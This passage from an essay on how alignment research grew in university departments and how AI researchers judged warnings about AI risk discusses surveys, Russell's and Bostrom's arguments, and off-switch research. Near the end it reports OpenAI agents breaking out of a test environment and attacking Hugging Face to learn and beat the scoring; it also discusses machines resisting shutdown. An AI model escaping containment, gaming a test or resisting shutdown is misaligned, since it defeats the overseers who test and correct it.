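| Oxford (engineering and computer science) | None with a large group | Some interested professors were | Machine learning | FHI scholarships | Scattered work |
| Michigan and Cornell | None | Interested professors were | Markets; complexity theory | 2015 grants, link to CHAI | No comparable centre |

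The table omits doctoral students because all these universities had plenty. No group could train researchers without them, but they don't explain why Berkeley differs from Michigan. Being near an AI company doesn't explain the differences between universities either. Oxford and Cambridge are both within easy reach of DeepMind in London, yet neither has a centre like CHAI, while MIT has an active group even though OpenAI and Anthropic are across the continent in San Francisco. Hiring rules don't explain the differences, since technical departments in several countries hired people who openly worked on alignment.

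Every university where technical faculty successfully took up alignment had a technical professor who made it a main subject and was allowed to supervise doctoral students. The clearest failures had no such professor. Tenure helped but was not necessary, since Hadfield-Menell and Steinhardt succeeded without it. Almost all the universities had research suited to alignment. Outside money helped groups grow, but Michigan, Cornell and Oxford had some too.

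Explaining a department's alignment group by the presence of a professor who cares about alignment is partly circular, since a professor who builds such a group will naturally care about it. Where these professors came from is more informative. Hadfield-Menell, Steinhardt and Krueger were all working on alignment before their departments made them professors, while Russell, Bowman and Bengio turned to it in mid-career. None of them seems to have needed a university plan for AI safety. Departments mostly acquired alignment research by hiring a good machine learning researcher who happened to care about it, or by already employing one.

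NYU fits poorly with the idea that everything depends on a committed founder. Bowman says on his personal page that he led the group from 2022 to 2024 and is now at Anthropic on long-term leave. By that reasoning, the group should have faded after he left, as Cambridge's did, but NYU (2026) announced in July that the group had joined a Microsoft programme for testing AI systems. The announcement still lists Bowman as a leader, alongside He He, an assistant professor of computer science.

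The most likely reason for the difference is that NYU had other professors who could take over. One committed person may be enough to start a group, but it can't continue after that person leaves unless a colleague can admit new students. If so, MIT's group is more fragile than its list of papers suggests, and Berkeley's alignment research would probably survive Russell's retirement. However, this explanation is based on only two groups that lost their founders, and the NYU group is still young.

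### Companies, computers and joint posts

Bowman's career shows how a company can weaken a university group without ending it. By 2024 he was still advising research at NYU but no longer accepting new students, who would have been the university's next alignment researchers. Companies generally pay much more than universities, but their models may attract researchers just as much. Researchers can study the most advanced systems more closely, and often earlier, at the companies that build them.

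Oxford has lost graduates in this way too. Mrinank Sharma, who has an Oxford doctorate in machine learning, joined Anthropic in 2023 and led its safeguards research team, though he resigned in 2026, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic, xAI Execs Disconnect From AI Ethical Concerns To Face Reality*. Companies now attract philosophers as well. Google DeepMind, for example, hired Henry Shevlin from CFI. Philosophers need less computing power than technical researchers do, but those who study whether a model has beliefs or feelings also benefit from working where people build it.

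Some money goes the other way, from companies to universities. Microsoft's programme came with a gift of $25,000 that NYU's group may spend as it likes. That is less than half the yearly budget of a typical 2015 project, and even that budget was too small to support a student. The connection to Microsoft's red team, which attacks the company's systems to find weaknesses, may be worth more to the group than the cash. A gift this small gives Microsoft little influence over the group, though some academics would worry about taking any money from a company whose products they might test.

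Other professors have built organisations outside the university while keeping their posts. Steinhardt is an associate professor and the co-founder and chief executive of Transluce, according to the Hertz Foundation's *Jacob Steinhardt*. Bengio launched a non-profit laboratory, LawZero, in 2025 to develop safer kinds of AI. An outside organisation can hire engineers and buy computers without asking a department, much as the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative did for CHAI, but the professor may have less time for students.

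Many of these researchers hold joint posts, but the posts rarely involve philosophy. Steinhardt's is in statistics and computer science, and Bowman's is in linguistics, data science and computer science. Departments that share methods find it easier to agree on what good work looks like. Conitzer comes closest to the combination FHI might have wanted, since he also took charge of technical work at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI. He was already an established computer scientist, so he did not need philosophers to judge his algorithms.

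## Did machine learning researchers trust the computer scientists more?

Bostrom and Russell gave similar warnings about advanced AI, but Bostrom was a philosopher and Russell had co-written the textbook from which many AI researchers learned their subject. If those researchers judged a warning partly by who gave it, they should have taken Russell more seriously, and they probably did. But most researchers who answered a survey about his argument in 2016 thought the problem could wait, and the two most famous converts changed their minds only when AI improved faster than they had expected.

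### The quarrel over *Superintelligence*

Musk, Gates and Stephen Hawking, some of the best-known people who shared Bostrom's concern, were not AI researchers, as a former Microsoft employee pointed out in Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015). The former employee also quoted Oren Etzioni, a computer science professor who ran the Allen Institute for AI. Etzioni thought the popular fear of AI was wrong because "it equates intelligence with autonomy".

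That is a fair criticism of many films, but Bostrom's machines need only a goal that somebody gave them, not a will of their own. Two advocates of safety research had already tried to correct this misreading in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014). They feared that a machine would kill people as a side effect of something else, not that it would "wake up" and decide to kill them. They also expected human-level machines later than AI scientists tended to, which may have surprised critics who thought they were predicting imminent disaster.

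In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent an anonymous survey on Etzioni's behalf to 193 of its fellows, people it had honoured for long and significant work in the field. The survey gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and its only question was when we would achieve it. Eighty fellows (41%) replied, according to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*. None chose the next ten years, 7.5% chose ten to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% said never.

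That September Etzioni published the results in *MIT Technology Review* under a headline stating that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. He counted the largest group of respondents, who thought superintelligence was more than 25 years away, as unworried because he considered anything that distant to be beyond the foreseeable horizon.

Russell had been one of the fellows who answered "more than 25 years". He wrote a reply, *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, with Allan Dafoe, who was then at Yale and later joined FHI. They objected that Etzioni had asked for a date, not about a threat, and had then used Russell's date as evidence against Russell's own opinion. Bostrom, too, thought the experts' forecasts gave too little weight to late dates. Dafoe and Russell added that, by Etzioni's reasoning, we should also ignore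 the worst effects of climate change.

Bostrom had in fact asked about harm, in a questionnaire that he and Müller sent to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 and reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016). They sent it because some people took the risk seriously and others dismissed it as science fiction. One group was the hundred most cited AI researchers. According to Dafoe and Russell's summary, more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level machines would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. That 15% includes outcomes that are only bad on balance, so the result is less alarming than it sounds.

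Dafoe and Russell were right about what the poll had measured, but they too overstated its result. They wrote that Etzioni could equally have announced that 75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable, but an expert can expect superintelligence without thinking it inevitable.

Etzioni's article quoted an anonymous AAAI fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. In a response dated 2 November 2016, Etzioni apologised for this, said he had also apologised to Bostrom by email, and listed three points on which he agreed with "Professors Dafoe & Russell". One was that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He still disagreed about many of the details. Russell's standing may have helped make the argument more polite, but embarrassment over the Trump remark would explain the change of tone just as well.

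### FHI goes to the AI conferences

Bostrom's colleagues at Oxford knew that AI practitioners doubted their work. Sandberg recalls that many of FHI's topics once "elicited sneers of derision". FHI's researchers began to publish regularly at AI conferences partly because of practitioners' doubts. He says they also found the work interesting, and he thinks their efforts helped make technical AI safety a credible field.

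Until then they had mostly hosted the discussion themselves. FHI's Winter Intelligence conference of December 2012, for example, ran alongside a conference on artificial general intelligence in Oxford. Hosts can choose sympathetic speakers, but anyone who submits a paper elsewhere has to satisfy referees who may think the subject is silly.

Armstrong's work on the off switch moved gradually from an institute report in 2010 to a conference workshop in 2015 and a main conference in 2016, by which time he had co-authors outside the university. CHAI, by contrast, usually aimed for the most selective conferences.

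However, a conference paper is limited evidence of trust. Referees could check Orseau and Armstrong's proofs about Q-learning without believing that a machine would ever resist being switched off. This helped FHI, because it could get a result accepted before anyone shared the concern behind it. But we can't tell from a list of such papers how many referees came to share that concern.

Citation counts have a similar weakness. Developers cite TruthfulQA, or the general knowledge test that former CHAI student Dan Hendrycks helped create, because they have run their models on it, and they can do so without having any opinion about existential risk. Citation counts would therefore favour whichever centre had produced the most popular benchmark. They would also include citations of *Superintelligence* by people who rejected its arguments.

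### Russell's argument on a questionnaire

Showing researchers an argument is a better way to find out what they think of it. For their 2017 paper *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues did this with an excerpt from Russell. They contacted 1,634 people who had published at the 2015 NeurIPS and ICML conferences, and 352 (21%) replied. The survey ran in May and June 2016, before CHAI opened.

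The excerpt came from a 2014 online discussion. Russell argued that a machine's objective may not match human values, and that a capable machine will try to survive and acquire resources. The second point is Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, though Russell didn't use that name. Researchers were judging an idea that both men held, presented in the computer scientist's words and under his name.

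Seventy per cent of the researchers thought that Russell's argument pointed to at least a moderately important problem, although only 5% put it among the most important in the field. Another 19% thought the problem unimportant, and 11% thought it was not a real problem. But 63% considered it less valuable to work on at that time than other problems in the field, and only about 8% considered it more valuable. A third expected it to be harder than other problems, and about a quarter expected it to be easier.

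The same survey included a question on the intelligence explosion, the idea that machines able to do AI research would very quickly become far superior to people. Grace and colleagues cite Bostrom's book and a 1966 paper by the mathematician I. J. Good for the argument. Half the respondents thought it was probably wrong, and 29% thought it was probably right. Russell's argument seems to have received more support, but the two questions differ, because a researcher can agree that an argument identifies an important problem without thinking that a particular chain of events is likely.

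To isolate the effect of Russell's name, a survey would have to show half the researchers the same passage attributed to Bostrom. Grace's team did not do this, although three of its five members were affiliated with Bostrom's institute, FHI. The institute also helped fund the survey, and the team thanked Bostrom for inspiring it.

Eminent researchers may have been less likely to answer the survey. The people who replied had 2,741 citations on average, compared with 4,528 for a sample of those who did not. The team considered the differences between the groups small, and a few very famous people can raise an average a great deal. But this is still a weakness, because outsiders often treat the survey as the view of the field's leaders.

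AI Impacts, the research organisation where Grace works, asked about Russell's argument again in the summer of 2022. Nearly 60% of respondents chose one of the two strongest answers about the problem's importance, compared with 39% in 2016. The share who thought it less valuable to work on than other problems had fallen to about 40%.

Russell was already a famous professor of computer science in 2016, so his status cannot explain the change. His centre may have contributed to it, since by 2022 CHAI's students had spent six years presenting papers to the kind of people who answered the survey. *Human Compatible* had also come out, and companies had built much more capable language models. The survey results are not enough to separate these possible causes. ChatGPT was not one of them, because OpenAI released it that November, after the survey.

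### Why did the estimates rise?

AI Impacts has run four rounds of the survey. The fullest account of the latest round is Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. Researchers answered that round in December 2024, but the results came out only in September 2026. The third column of the table gives the year by which the researchers thought there was an even chance of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The last column gives the median probability of human extinction or a similarly terrible outcome, though that question was worded differently in 2016.

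| Round | Replies analysed | Even chance of machines better at every task | Median chance of extinction or similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 5% |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 10% |

The median risk estimate did not change between 2016 and 2023, even though CHAI grew throughout those years and Russell published his book midway through them. It doubled in the following round, after the expected arrival of such machines had moved almost 20 years closer. This suggests that the estimates rose more because of better machines than because of better arguments. But people tend to give round numbers, so a fairly small shift in opinion can move a median from 5% to 10%. The organisers had also widened the survey in 2023, from two conferences to six conferences and journals.

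In 2016, 48% of respondents wanted society to give safety research more priority. That share was 69% in 2022 and 72% in the latest round. Researchers evidently came to approve of the work before they raised their estimates of the danger. One would expect this if safety research had become a normal part of machine learning, with its own papers and doctoral students, and a centre like CHAI could have helped make it one.

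The risk figures have attracted a lot of criticism. Grace, Stewart and colleagues published the 2023 round in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), and newspapers reported that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Scientific American soon published a rebuttal, *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Grace thinks misunderstandings have led people to underrate the survey, and she answered the main objections in AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

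The survey's results are open to doubt, partly because only 10% of the researchers invited to the latest round replied. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that people who are optimistic about what AI can achieve may be more likely to take part. The answers also depended heavily on wording. When the organisers asked about machines that could do every job, instead of every task, the predicted date moved from 2042 to 2098. Respondents who give such different answers to similar questions have probably not thought very precisely about either.

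Estimates also vary widely around the medians. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania points out that a quarter of the researchers in the latest round put the risk at 1% or less and another quarter put it at 25% or more. He concludes that the field cannot agree on anything. He is right about the size of the danger, but researchers agree more about what to do, at least on safety research.

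Portfolio mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their primary concern in free-text answers. In the AI Impacts survey, 83% thought the spread of false information through AI deserved substantial or extreme concern, 77% said the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion, and only 46% said so of a powerful AI with badly set goals. The subjects that worried most respondents are closer to the work of the Cambridge centres than to Berkeley's work or to *Superintelligence*.

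### The writer or the writing?

In March 2022 Vael Gates interviewed around 100 AI experts, presented the standard arguments for existential risk and asked what they thought. Gates found that machine learning researchers prefer texts written for them by other machine learning researchers, and that they prefer more technical and less philosophical texts. This is the most direct evidence that the writer's field matters, but the two preferences are difficult to separate because people who build learning systems usually write about them in a technical way.

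Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, describes Gates's findings and uses 42 of the interviews to design a new survey. He turned the most common objections into nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", and asked people how far they agreed. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, and 111 took part, two-thirds of them academics.

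The respondents knew little about the theory of AI safety. Sixty-three per cent had never heard of instrumental convergence or had heard only the name, and the figure for academics was 70%, even though Bostrom had published his article on it 13 years earlier and Turner and his colleagues had proved theorems about a version of it in a 2021 NeurIPS paper. The idea had spread further than the term, since 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AI systems would develop drives towards self-preservation and control.

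Field found that people fell into two clusters, those who saw AI as a controllable tool and those who expected it to become an uncontrollable agent. The first group knew less about safety research. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, the study of how people could supervise systems more capable than themselves, 15% thought we could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

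The evidence that learning about AI risk makes researchers more concerned is weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence explained only about 5% of the variation in whether people thought catastrophic risks were overstated. The causation could also run the other way, because researchers who consider the danger absurd have little reason to read about it. And most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a fellowship in Cambridge that Field also belonged to. Such people are bound to be both well informed and worried, which makes the link look stronger than it may be among ordinary machine learning researchers.

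Field also ran a small experiment in which he randomly gave each person one of four texts: an extract from Russell, apparently from the same essay that Grace's team had used; a warning by the technologist Bill Joy; a dramatic scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former FHI intern; or a magazine article about AI that did not mention existential risk. Readers found Russell's text the most convincing, but hardly anybody's opinions changed. Only 87 people reached this stage, or about 22 for each text, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. None of the four writers was a philosopher, and the texts differed in so many ways that Russell's better rating may have had nothing to do with his department.

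Some readers' comments suggest what they disliked. One complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and another said that a scientist should know better than to extend a line on a graph into the future. A third wrote that intelligence and autonomy are separate, and that language models have no motives of their own. Etzioni had made the same objection ten years earlier.

### Converts and sceptics

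Judea Pearl, who won the Turing Award for his work on probabilistic and causal reasoning, wrote in an endorsement of *Human Compatible* that the book had made him "a convert" to Russell's concerns. He contrasted Russell, a leading authority on AI, with "outside alarmists and futurists". Publishers choose endorsements to sell books, but this one is still good evidence that Pearl cared whether the warning came from inside the field.

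Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks led to modern AI, is a different case. He discussed the future with Bostrom at a meeting in London in 2015, which Raffi Khatchadourian described in the *New Yorker*. Hinton was gloomy about how governments would use very intelligent machines, but did not expect any before 2070. He left Google in May 2023 and told the *New York Times* that he had once thought such machines were 30 to 50 years away or more, and that he no longer did. He had heard Bostrom's warning years before, but had lacked a reason to think it urgent.

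Hinton has since become one of the most prominent people to warn of extinction. He told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate", and added that nobody knows how to estimate it (International Business Times, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, 2026).

Bengio also knew the argument well before he acted on it. In October 2019, when *Human Compatible* came out, he joined a debate on Facebook between Russell and Yann LeCun. LeCun led AI research at Facebook and had shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton. Russell repeated his argument about the coffee-fetching robot and called it a matter of simple mathematics, and Bengio asked LeCun to answer it. Bengio began to warn the public himself more than three years later. In a talk that International Business Times quotes, he explained that researchers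 had expected advanced AI in decades or centuries, but "it might be just in a few years".

LeCun answered that the danger would arise only if people were clever enough to build a superintelligent machine and foolish enough to give it such a goal without safeguards. Garfinkel, at FHI, objected to Bostrom on similar grounds, arguing that engineers choose their designs with care. So the disagreement did not simply set computer scientists against philosophers. Russell failed to persuade LeCun even though LeCun could hardly have dismissed him as an outsider.

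*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) collects experts' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe. LeCun's estimate is 0%, while that of Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, is close to 100%. Working in a computer science department evidently does not determine what a person thinks about the risk. Researchers in other technical subjects disagree too. The newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* asked 50 researchers and experts in the Nordic countries for the chance of such a catastrophe by 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, the most pessimistic were three mathematics professors at Chalmers University in Gothenburg, who said 60 to 80%. Other respondents thought the evidence for a disaster was very weak, and some refused to guess.

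Russell's personal standing is the easiest factor to separate from his centre, because it came first. When Open Philanthropy decided to fund CHAI in 2016, it already considered him "an effective communicator with a good reputation throughout the field". He had earned that reputation through decades of work in a computer science department, and probably could not have earned it among AI researchers anywhere else. But a new assistant professor in the same department would not have shared it.

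### Company researchers take over the warning

The people who now get the most attention for such warnings work for AI companies, or recently did. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of racing to build systems they cannot fully control or understand. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, agreed that the danger was real and put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training models on people's ratings, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon, as Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*.

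Machine learning researchers can't accuse the computer scientists of never having built anything. The computer scientists can also point to a reported case of machines doing something harmful as a means to an ordinary goal, which Bostrom had to ask his readers to imagine in 2014. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the test was scored and to beat it.

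Company researchers also have a credibility problem, because their warnings that AI is terrifyingly powerful can sound like advertising. The non-profit Palisade Research recently published interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, compared humanity's chances to a coin toss. Mary Phuong of DeepMind invited viewers to be suspicious of her because the laboratory pays her, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Palisade admits its sample is not representative. It found people through its own contacts, and members of safety teams were especially likely to take part.

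The surveys of conference authors have the opposite bias. They probably underrepresent researchers at the leading companies, which publish less and less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its names. The decline in publishing also weakens CHAI's strategy of winning over the field through its most selective conferences. The strategy still reaches professors and students, but fewer of the people who build the most capable systems now present their work there.

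Outside the companies, opinion remains mixed. The news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers in October 2026, and almost four in ten wanted to slow development of the most advanced systems. Thirty per cent found it very plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% found it somewhat plausible. Most saw the greatest dangers in how people might use the technology, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The sample is small, but the answers resemble those in the much larger AI Impacts survey.

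A university post may still help a researcher whom the public would otherwise suspect of promoting a product, though many professors now also have companies or non-profit organisations. When the Los Angeles Times quoted David Krueger, a professor in Montreal, on the dangers of handing decisions to AI, it introduced him as the chief executive of Evitable, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from AI.
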